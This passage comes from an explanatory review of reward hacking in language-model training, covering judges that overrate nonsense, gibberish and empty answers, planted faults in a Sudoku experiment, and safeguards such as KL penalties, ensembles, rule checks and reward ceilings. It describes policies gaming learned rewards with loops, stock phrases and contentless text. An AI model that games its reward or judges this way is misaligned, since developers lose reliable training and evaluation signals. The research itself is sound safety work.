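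The instructions a model receives could also affect its scores. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), GPT-5 looked for one type of bad writing at a time, following a written definition of each. GPT-5's explanations mostly concerned factual errors, jargon and lack of clarity, so the same model can object to jargon when told to look for faults in writing. It would be easy to test whether such instructions would lower its marks for Heilig's sentences.

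OpenAI may have tried to fix the problem. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered later training data through his publication. Either way, the effect remained in GPT-5.4, so recognising particular phrases hadn't changed how the models judged new ones. ETS's detector has a similar limit, since it flags BABEL's style but doesn't change e-rater's scoring formula.

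Models from different companies can rate literature differently. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with human raters more closely than OpenAI's GPT-4o did. GPT-4o tended to score texts by language models above texts by people, and in one case its ratings were negatively correlated with a human rater's. The study did not test deliberate nonsense, and both models are older than GPT-5, so it is only a reason not to assume that Heilig's results apply to every model.

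### Could models pass the taste on?

AI companies increasingly use language models to judge other models' output during development. Heilig therefore suggests that a tendency to overrate nonsense could pass from one version to the next. A judge with this tendency would reward a new model for writing nonsense, and the new model might then rate nonsense highly when used as a judge.

His evidence is that the effect persisted through successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It would persist if each version learned to rate nonsense highly from an earlier version's ratings, but also if the versions shared pretraining data, human preference data or the same underlying network. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same texts, one with ratings from a judge that scores nonsense highly and the other with ratings from a judge that doesn't.

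Reward models trained on a judge's verdicts don't always acquire the judge's weaknesses. Multi-sub RM, for example, was trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts but didn't acquire that model's tendency to accept contentless answers. A judge's preference for high-flown nonsense should likewise carry over only if the rated texts contain enough high-flown prose for the preference to affect the ratings. This is more likely in training for fiction than for mathematics.

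Heilig also ran his experiments on finished chat models prompted to act as judges. The reward models that OpenAI used to train them are separate networks or separate uses of a network, and they might score the same sentences differently. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested overrated jargon and vagueness, which is some indirect evidence that OpenAI's reward models would overrate Heilig's sentences too, though the answers in that study were readable and responded to ordinary questions.

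A reward model trained specifically to rate writing was also a poor guide to the faults that readers notice. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* compared its scores with the number of passages that annotators had marked as faulty. The strength of the correlation was 0.48 for news articles but only 0.19 for answers to search questions. The texts were ordinary prose, and most scored between 5.5 and 7.5, so this doesn't show how the reward model would score high-flown nonsense.

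### Are people any better?

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that nonsense can "short circuit" an AI's judgement. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost every form of reasoning has blind spots.

Some experiments with readers support him. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes research in which people read identical metaphors under different author labels. They found the metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when the label named a famous twentieth-century poet than when it named a computer program. People evidently supply meaning when they expect to find it. These readers were influenced by the label, though, whereas Heilig's models responded to changes in the text itself.

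Readers can also find serious poetry as senseless as nonsense verse. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) had people rate Czech poems by human and AI authors. Among the human-written poems, nonsense verse averaged 1.71 for making sense and serious modern verse 1.61, a difference that wasn't significant. Readers did notice that the nonsense poems were less serious. Unlike Heilig's sentences, the nonsense verse rhymed and was playful, and a rating for making sense doesn't measure quality. Still, the result suggests that people wouldn't reject a text as literature just because it lacks obvious meaning.

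The comparison with essay graders is less favourable to Shevlin's view. According to Cahill and colleagues, human readers easily recognise BABEL essays as nonsense and would score them much lower than e-rater did. An exam essay is supposed to make an argument, so its readers have a reason to mark down one that doesn't. People may therefore tolerate obscure poetry nearly as much as GPT does, but obscure arguments much less. A proper test would have people and models rate the same sentences, once as fiction and once as part of an argument.

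Even if people share the weakness, Shevlin thinks it could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". His example is academic journals that use language models to review submissions, where an author could add impressive-sounding nonsense to a paper without first training anything against the reviewer.

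## Which causes explain which cases

The failures described so far involve different kinds of judge, and no single cause explains all of them. In the table, "missing coverage" means the judge's training data contained little or no text of the kind it overrated.

| Case | Judge | Bad text | Found by | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Scalar reward model | One rude template | Ordinary training, weak KL penalty | Missing coverage |
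| Long answers | Scalar reward models | Padding | Ordinary training | Preferred answers in the data tended to be longer |
| Translation with BLEURT | Network trained on human ratings | One hotel review | Ordinary training, no KL penalty | Missing coverage, though nobody isolated it |
| Translation with BARTScore | A language model's probabilities | "Mallorca!" repeated | Ordinary training, no KL penalty | Repetition makes text more probable |
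| Step-by-step mathematics | Process reward models | Empty or repeated steps | Ordinary training | Adding up the step scores |
| Near-empty answers | LLM judges | "Thought process:", a colon, a brace | Ordinary training, then direct testing | Several, including judges that supply the answer themselves |
| Three leading reward models | Scalar reward models | Repeated prompts, gibberish in long text, no punctuation | Deliberate search | Missing coverage |
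| Gibberish above GPT-5 | Scalar reward models | Fragments of words and code | Deliberate search | Missing coverage, but what raises the score is unknown |
| BABEL essays | Weighted sum of features | High-flown nonsense | Direct testing | A formula applied outside the range of student essays |
| Literary nonsense | GPT-5 models as judges | High-flown nonsense | Direct testing | Unknown |

Missing coverage appears most often, but it is also the easiest cause to propose after the fact, because almost any strange text is rare in the training data. It therefore needs to be tested against the other causes.

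### Three faults planted in Sudoku

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, distinguish three ways in which a learned reward can favour bad text. Labellers may make the same mistake on a group of examples. A feature may happen to accompany good examples without making them good. Or the data may leave out some kind of text, so training doesn't determine its score. They introduced each fault in a toy problem where a program can check every answer.

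The task was Sudoku, in which no row, column or 3×3 block of a 9×9 grid may repeat a number. A small policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, in row order, and had to fill in the rest. Its reward came from a classifier trained on labelled grids to estimate the probability that the finished grid was valid.

| Planted fault | Labelled grids | Classifier's accuracy in tests | Average reward in training | Valid grids from the policy |
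|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000,000 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Accidental feature | 400,000 | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Missing examples | 400,000 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, 500 of the million labels were wrong, marking invalid grids as valid. Those 500 grids were the only ones in the data that ended in 7. The classifier then accepted all of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, and the policy optimised for the classifier's score soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. The wrong labels did little harm without this optimisation. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, still got 74.7% right.

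The classifier went wrong because its data contained 500 wrong labels and no correctly labelled invalid grids ending in 7. In ordinary data, about one grid in nine ends in 7, so about 55,000 correctly labelled invalid grids would have outweighed the errors.

The accidental feature in the second experiment was a last row without repeated numbers. Every valid grid has one, but 99.9% of the invalid grids in the data didn't, because nine random digits all differ only about once in 1,068 draws. A classifier could therefore score 99.9% by checking only the last row. In the first 1,500 training steps, the policy wrote 133,283 grids with no repeats in the last row. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, and the invalid ones earned an average reward of 0.98.

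Even grids with a repeat in the last row earned 0.67 on average, although the classifier had rejected nearly all such grids in its tests. Missing coverage probably contributed here too, because the invalid grids in the classifier's training data were random, whereas a partly trained policy presumably writes nearly valid ones.

In the third experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. This is the clearest evidence for missing coverage as a cause, because Pang and colleagues chose exactly what to leave out of the data.

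### The same faults in real text

Real data rarely shows which fault is responsible. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation system on a reward for each word. The reward came from a network that had learned to predict whether a word lay in an error-free stretch, using translations in which experts had marked up to five serious errors each. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked. As the translation system trained, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters, and its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, down from 23.1 before.

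When the group retrained the reward and the policy, the policy came to favour the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the expert data and was error-free about 95% of the time. The policy wrote, for example, that some parents "have been able to conduct the campaign day". In another run, it favoured the phrase "in accordance with".

The group treats these as accidental features, which is plausible but doesn't fully explain the choice of words. Each translation had at most five marked errors, so most ordinary words were probably error-free in most cases too. An ellipsis or a vague verb fits into almost any sentence, so the network may have had few training examples in which one was wrong. Nobody tested this by retraining the reward model on data with more misplaced ellipses.

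A summarising system produced near-empty text for a different reason. It was trained to write a summary that agreed with every article in a group, and its reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had only one or two tokens. Pang and colleagues present this as missing coverage, but they also note that such a summary is technically faithful, since it contains almost nothing that an article could contradict. Even a perfect faithfulness classifier might have accepted it, and the reward had no term for usefulness.

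BLEURT is a clearer case of missing coverage. The group measured repetition as the share of three-word sequences that had already appeared in a translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 human-rated translations used to train BLEURT had a share above 40%. In German-to-English training, highly repetitive translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. Repetition increased as training went on, while the average BLEURT score on the whole test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5.

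Repetition therefore barely changed BLEURT's scores for these sentences. A policy can develop a fault even if the reward model doesn't overrate it, because a fault that isn't penalized can spread for other reasons, such as the rising probability of repeated words. The result may also explain why Yan and colleagues saw so little harm from BLEURT in the same direction, since damage confined to very long sentences would hardly change an average.

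### Testing the missing-coverage account

If reward models give bad text high scores because their training data lacks examples of it, adding such examples should lower the scores. The scores fell when Zhao and colleagues added truncated answers to a judge's training data, and when Bukharin and colleagues added the bad responses their search found.

This is good evidence that the missing examples mattered, but adding examples can also fix a fault that has another cause. Correctly labelled grids ending in 7 would have fixed the first Sudoku classifier, whose fault came from wrong labels, and would also fix a classifier that inherited a bias from pretraining.

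Missing training examples can't be the whole cause, because most unfamiliar text doesn't score high. On the reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, random tokens almost never beat GPT-5's answers, and the attacking policy's scrambled sentences succeeded only 1.1% of the time before it had learned anything. The Sudoku classifier, by contrast, accepted 66% of the invalid grids with unfamiliar endings.

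The same contrast appears within a single judge, Multi-sub RM, which Zhao and colleagues repaired. Its original data had no truncated answers, but this gap led to errors on only some kinds of questions. The judge accepted 5.2% of contentless responses to open-ended questions and none on grade-school arithmetic or the AIME competition problems.

The absence of a kind of text from the training data therefore allows a high score but doesn't cause one. Resemblance to good examples is one possible cause. An invalid grid ending in 5 looks almost the same as a valid grid, and a truncated answer looks like the start of a good one. But a page of random tokens resembles nothing that labellers preferred, so resemblance doesn't explain the gibberish that outscored GPT-5. A search had to find that gibberish among an enormous number of low-scoring strings.

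### Reward models that barely use the prompt

A reward model whose scores depend little on the prompt could give the same text a high score for every prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as one asking what RAM stands for in computing and another asking about ROM.

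Call the prompts A and B and their correct responses a and b. The group measured how often a reward model r satisfied each of two conditions:

response consistency: r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency: r(A, a) > r(B, a)

The first checks that the right response scores higher than the wrong one for a given prompt. The second checks that a response scores higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

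The examples came from four sets of human-rated text, covering technical questions, translation, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. An automatic similarity measure selected prompts that were close in wording but not equivalent. The reward models were 7-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on preference data from the same four sets. For comparison, three of the researchers judged 100 examples by majority vote.

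| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One reward model per task | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| One reward model for all tasks | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On news summaries, response consistency was only 47.7%, meaning that about half the time the reward model scored the summary of a different article higher than the article's own summary.

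The instruction-consistency figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. For example, a reward model might score the right answer 3 and the wrong one −1 for both the RAM and the ROM question. If all its scores for the RAM question were 10 points lower, it would still rank every pair correctly. But the RAM answer would then score −7 with its own question and −1 with the ROM question, so the model would fail the second condition. Shen and colleagues expected lower results here, since training ranks responses, not prompts.

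Response consistency doesn't have this problem, because both scores belong to the same prompt. The result is probably poor because both responses in a training pair normally address the prompt, so a reward model can fit the labels by comparing style, length or fluency without checking whether a response answers the question. In that sense, neglect of the prompt is another result of missing coverage, since the data lacks good answers to the wrong question.

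The group also fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in the Contrast Instructions format and used it to train a policy. In a human evaluation on 500 technical questions, this policy gave more useful answers than one trained with a standard reward model. Two less demanding fixes, swapping in synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of similar training examples, raised response consistency only from 53.6% to 57.3%.

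Newer reward models are much better at recognizing whether ordinary text answers the prompt. The Llama-based Skywork model scored 98.4 on the part of RewardBench 2 where the wrong responses answer a slightly different request. Yet the same model gave high scores to gibberish unrelated to any prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacking policy on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and the patterns it learned still earned high scores on 100 prompts from a separate collection. The score for such text apparently depends little on the prompt. Pairing gibberish written for one prompt with a different prompt and scoring it again would test this directly.

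BLEURT similarly gave a hotel review 0.90 against the reference "a". Neglect of the prompt explains the Reddit summaries less well. The policy adapted its template to each post, perhaps because the reward model used some of the post's content.

### Habits left over from pretraining

When the training comparisons don't determine a score, the pretrained model that the reward model was built from may do so. Christian and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2025 by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest, best or worst thing ever. Nine of the models came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All were based on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

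In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above average, which is consistent with random text scoring low.

The group then compared the scores with how common each word is in English. If the scores depended only on how well a word answers the question, a word's frequency shouldn't matter after accounting for its emotional tone. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, that scored more common words significantly higher.

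| Question | Before allowing for tone | After allowing for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Positive words tend to be common, and they are good answers to the first two questions, so tone explains part of the apparent preference for common words on those questions. On the question about the worst thing ever, common positive words are bad answers, yet common words still scored higher in eight models. This is the best evidence of a real preference for common words. The group suggests that the pretrained model's tendency to predict common words carries over into the reward. That would raise the scores of fluent, generic text more than those of gibberish.

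Similar reward models also disagreed widely, including two from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to pieces of code. Both also gave very low scores to some neutral words for minorities. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear often in rejected or unsafe training responses, which would make their presence an accidental feature, like the clean last row in Sudoku.

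The group compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs of Wikipedia subjects. The reward models scored over 7,000 of the same subjects as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs the same way, so two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model agreed with the visitors on about 65%. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, so the disagreement between reward models is more informative than their disagreement with the visitors.

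The search for longer answers used only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. "LOVE" scored 4.56, but "** LOVE **", with the asterisks used for bold text, scored 9.05. For the question about the worst thing ever, the search found a longer string that scored 7.52, which began "PHD HERE Never measurable" and ended with a claim to be the winner. Strings of programming terms scored lowest for every question. The high-scoring strings suggest that formatting and self-praise can raise the score of barely grammatical text, though one small model is weak evidence about reward models in general.

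None of this proves that pretraining is responsible. The choice of base model alone explained 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but its separate contribution was small once Christian and colleagues accounted for leaderboard position. They tested this properly in 2026 by training Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on the same preference data and saving copies of both during training. The two models' preferences for words of affection or achievement differed most at the start. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing, even though the data contained some 77,000 pairs.

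With other data, about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen. The original Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training. Pretraining therefore shapes scores, and preference data overrides its effect slowly. The experiment covered only sensible words about values, so it didn't test whether pretraining also determines which gibberish scores high. That is a reasonable guess, because the three models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked came from different base models and each had its own weakness.

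### Why LLM judges fail by other routes

A scalar reward model's score can keep rising on text far from its training data. This can't explain the mistakes of an LLM judge that replies only YES or NO, because it has no such scale. Those mistakes come from how the judge carries out the task. When the response is empty, for example, the judge can take the answer from somewhere else.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that how a judge model evaluates an answer depends on its size. In their account, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, compares text almost literally and so rejects nearly everything. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters match on loose similarity in meaning and accept too much. Those with 7 or 14 billion compare answers properly, and those with 32 or 72 billion solve the question themselves.

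Only the last step of this proposal has experimental support, which comes from the tests that left the question out of the prompt. But in those tests the 7-billion-parameter model, which supposedly compares answers carefully, still accepted the single word "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems, and it couldn't have done so by solving the problems, because it hadn't seen them.

Instructions don't reliably prevent these failures. General-Verifier's standard prompt includes the sentence "Do not solve the question by yourself", yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. Omni-Judge, which was built for olympiad mathematics, has to write out the student's final answer before comparing it with the reference. It still accepted a blank space on 49.9% of questions from many school and university subjects. When there is no answer to copy, a judge may fill in the reference answer, much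 as another judge read a lone brace as {0.3}.

The two kinds of judge therefore have opposite problems with the question. Scalar reward models in the Contrast Instructions test used it too little, while large LLM judges did better in mathematics when they couldn't see it. Gaps in the training data matter for both, but training on examples of empty answers teaches an LLM judge to check for an answer first, whereas it sets a scalar model's score for such answers, which earlier training had left unconstrained.

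### Interventions and correlations

Some causal claims rest on experiments that changed only a judge's training. These include the Sudoku experiments, the addition of truncated answers to Multi-sub RM's data, and the swap of Gemma for Llama. Singhal and colleagues similarly balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. In translation, Yan and colleagues changed which probability BARTScore measured, and the bad text changed too.

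Swapping the base model is the least specific of these interventions. Gemma and Llama differ in pretraining data, vocabulary, size and later fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the difference in scores.

Other experiments changed the text but kept the judge the same. OpenAI's researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries, Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to answers, and Heilig added far-fetched images to a plain scene. Such tests can show that a score responds to a feature, but not how the judge came to respond that way, so the cause of GPT-5's high marks for literary nonsense remains unknown.

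The other explanations are based on correlation or inference from examples. They include the preference for common words, the error-free ellipses, the hotel reviews in the translation corpus and the under-trained tokens in high-scoring gibberish.

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is the most extreme failure, and its causes are the least tested. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on their examples to future work. If a retrained model resisted a fresh search, that would support the missing-coverage explanation, but it wouldn't explain why those particular strings had scored so high. Explaining that would require training reward models from several base models on the same preference data, running the same search on each, and checking whether the winning strings changed with the base model.

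## How well training safeguards keep such text out

High-scoring nonsense does little harm if the policy never generates it. Training reinforces only text that the policy samples, and developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both barriers work much better against gibberish than against loops and stock phrases, so developers have added other safeguards.

### The price of gibberish

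The earlier 50-token string of gibberish has a starting probability of about e^−500. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always writing it is 25 points, so training would favor it only if it scored more than 25 points above the policy's usual responses. Writing it rarely doesn't help, because a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have an average penalty of about 0.25 points but would gain only 1% of the extra score.

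The exact solution of the penalised objective has a sharp threshold. If every other response scores the same and the string scores g points more, the odds that the optimal policy writes it are

e^(−500) × e^(g/β) = e^(20g − 500).

With g = 24, the policy writes the string about once in 485 million responses. With g = 26, it writes almost nothing else.

The policy would also have to sample the string before training could reinforce it, and the chance that a million samples from the starting model include it is about e^−486. An ordinary policy can reach such text only in small steps, each reinforcing something it already writes occasionally. Under a weak penalty those steps can add up, as they did for the policy that reached a divergence of 250 and ended its Reddit summaries with "pls halp".

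### Light and heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) conclude that whether a KL penalty reliably contains a reward model's errors depends on how common extreme errors are among the starting model's responses. They treat the score as true quality plus an error.

The error is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal distribution has light tails, and a draw more than ten standard deviations above its average turns up about once in 10^23 tries. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and a value above 1,000 turns up once in a billion tries.

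To see why this matters, pick a threshold t and make responses with scores above t more common, until they are a share c/t of the policy's output. Each is worth more than t points, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)].

For a gain of at least 10 points, this gives:

| Probability of exceeding t | KL divergence at t = 1,000 | KL divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
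|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 9.95 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping the penalty for departing from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all of its responses are still ones the starting model would have written. If quality is light-tailed, average quality then stays about the same while average reward grows without limit.

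If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's average quality without limit.

The independence condition is demanding. Suppose scores contain errors only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and those errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the very highest scores would belong to these middling responses, when their errors happened to be large and positive, so strict selection would pass over the best responses. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold scores fall. If they are right, light tails would rule out the unlimited failure but not the ordinary rise and fall.

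### What the measurements found

Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores. They used two reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so they also used a gradient method to search for high-scoring strings.

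The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise its average score by about 0.02. (The paper reports 0.026, but its two scores give 0.019.) For the same divergence, the policy could produce only the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's responses, which would raise the score far more.

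The group also deliberately built a heavy-tailed reward by adding a term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically during training to target a small divergence. The policy at first wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the", and later wrote little but "the", receiving rewards above a billion.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so the earlier search was probably too weak to show how high scores can go, a possibility Kwa and colleagues had allowed for. But how heavy the tail is depends on how probable high scores are under the starting model, and a search with no KL penalty and a scrambled vocabulary doesn't measure that.

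The number of possible sequences also makes an extreme score less surprising. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues scored eight random sequences, whose lowest and highest scores averaged −4.16 and −2.33, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.65. There are about e^24,000 possible sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the largest of N independent normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. For this N, that is about 220 standard deviations, or 140 points. The search found strings 47 points above the random average, which even a normal distribution would allow. This calculation is rough because real scores aren't independent and nobody knows whether the normal shape holds so far out.

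The group didn't report how probable these strings are, so it's unclear whether their reward would outweigh a KL penalty. Measuring their probabilities under an ordinary policy would settle this with little compute.

### Why loops and stock answers are harder to stop

The starting model sometimes writes loops and stock answers, so the penalty for them is tiny. The table compares the earlier examples and includes a case with a weaker penalty.

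| Text | Starting probability | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Penalty at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens of gibberish | e^−500 | 500 | 25 | 2.5 |
| A four-token phrase, ten times in a row | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| A stock opening with no answer after it | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

A reward model that overrates an empty opening by half a point would therefore do more damage than one that overrates this gibberish by 20 points.

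Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a deeper reason why the penalty is weak here. The starting model predicts human text, and a good predictor can't rule out behaviour merely because it hasn't seen it. In an unfamiliar situation, it must assign some probability to many continuations that no person would write, especially simple ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, once something unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with only a modest KL divergence from the predictor. The bound on that divergence depends on how briefly one can describe the reward and the event, and doesn't grow directly with the amount of training data.

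The penalty measures how far a policy is from the model, which only approximates the writing it was trained on. Suppose a careful writer never loops, and a model trained on that writer's work loops once in 1,000 responses. The model is an excellent imitation by the usual measure of prediction error, with a divergence of only 0.001. A policy identical to the model receives no penalty, even though it sometimes loops and the writer never would.

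The theorem concerns idealised predictors and very capable agents, so it doesn't prove anything about today's training loops. However, Cohen and colleagues found that Mixtral, a large open language model, rarely gave simple behaviours very low probability, and that a policy trained with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral exploited this. Repeating the last phrase is among the simplest behaviours. They propose a starting model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody has a practical version to test yet.

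If the danger of an error depends on how likely the policy is to write the text, one can measure the two together. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, do this for each training prompt by summing, over a set of bad responses,

(probability that the policy writes the response) × (points by which the reward model overrates it).

The bad responses were good answers taken from similar prompts, worse answers written by GPT-4, and text produced by an adversarial attack. The measure adjusts for length because long texts always have tiny probabilities. Dropping the prompts with the worst results improved the trained policy by 4.5%. However, the measure uses the policy from before reinforcement learning, so it can miss text that becomes likely only later.

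The same group found many reward model errors on ordinary text. When people compared two policies' responses to 1,000 prompts, the best reward model's preferences differed from theirs on roughly 40% of pairs. A KL penalty can't correct mistakes on text that the policy often writes.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and

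average − λ · variance.

Suppose four models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 12. Averaging the scores gives a reward of 4, so one faulty model doubles the reward. Using the lowest score gives 2. The third method subtracts λ times the variance from the average. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 4 − 8 = −4, and the policy learns to avoid the response.

One study repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model experiment with open models and, in half the tests, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its scores prevented overoptimisation in these tests, but simply averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy.

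Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model required β = 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles are therefore useful partly because they let developers use a weaker penalty.

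Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members came from five separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. Each was used to choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. The separately pretrained ensemble's choices won 90% of these comparisons, the shared ensemble's 87.3% and a single model's 85.3%. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell for many of the ensembles that shared a pretraining run. They fell for separately pretrained ensembles only when the members were very small.

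Reward models built from the same pretrained network start with the same internal representation of text. Fine-tuning them on the same preference pairs changes how each model uses that representation, but only for the kinds of text in the pairs. On other text, the models tend to extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that a score is right. Coste and colleagues' five models all started from the same network, which may be one reason they still needed a penalty. Pretraining five separate networks avoids some of this shared error, but few developers could afford to do so for a large reward model.

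Even when the members of an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared some errors because they all learned from the same preference data. In one dialogue dataset, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. After training, they made up roughly half of the policy's answers, whether it was trained with the ensemble or with any of three members alone. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble. Under another, trained to judge whether summaries were factual, they became shorter and left out numbers. If five models all give an empty summary 6 points, the average and the lowest score are both 6 and the variance is zero, so no way of combining the scores corrects the error.

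Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when a decision is close but underestimate it on examples far from the training data. Disagreement among the models did track quality in the bad text that Bukharin and colleagues searched for, but they had selected that text because the models disagreed about it.

### Rules written by hand

A developer who knows what bad text looks like can check for it without a learned judge. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks used to train a Tencent model that reads documents. A response gets zero reward if it exceeds its task's length limit or ends with a short unit of text repeated more than a certain number of times in a row. These checks work alongside a KL penalty, measures of transcription accuracy, and an LLM judge that compares answers to general questions with a reference.

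Persuasive wording or a colon can't change a program's output, and a policy can't raise its reward with a loop that the program catches. But the rule would miss a loop followed by one ordinary sentence, or one whose repeated unit is a long paragraph. It would also miss the Reddit template and the hotel review, which recur from one response to the next. The length limit doesn't catch answers that are too short. The rule could also penalize good output, such as a table that ends in a row of empty cells, because the cells repeat.

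A reward of zero also penalizes a response only if good responses earn more than zero. They do on accuracy measures that run from 0 to 1, but a scalar reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If its scores for ordinary responses averaged −5, setting the reward for loops to zero would encourage the policy to write them.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Another approach keeps the reward model and limits how much any response can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

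σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response. In the main experiments they averaged it over ten reference responses, though one worked nearly as well.

A response that beats the reference by 3 points earns a reward of 0.95, and one that beats it by 26 earns almost 1, so gibberish with an enormous score gains at most 0.05 over a good answer. This ceiling also makes the KL penalty far more effective, because a penalty above 1 outweighs any possible reward. At β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, the penalty for always writing the same text exceeds 1 if the text's starting probability is below e^−200, which rules out the e^−500 string. The penalty for the loop in the table above would still be only 0.07, and if the loop scored 3 points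 above the reference, it would gain 0.45 over an average response.

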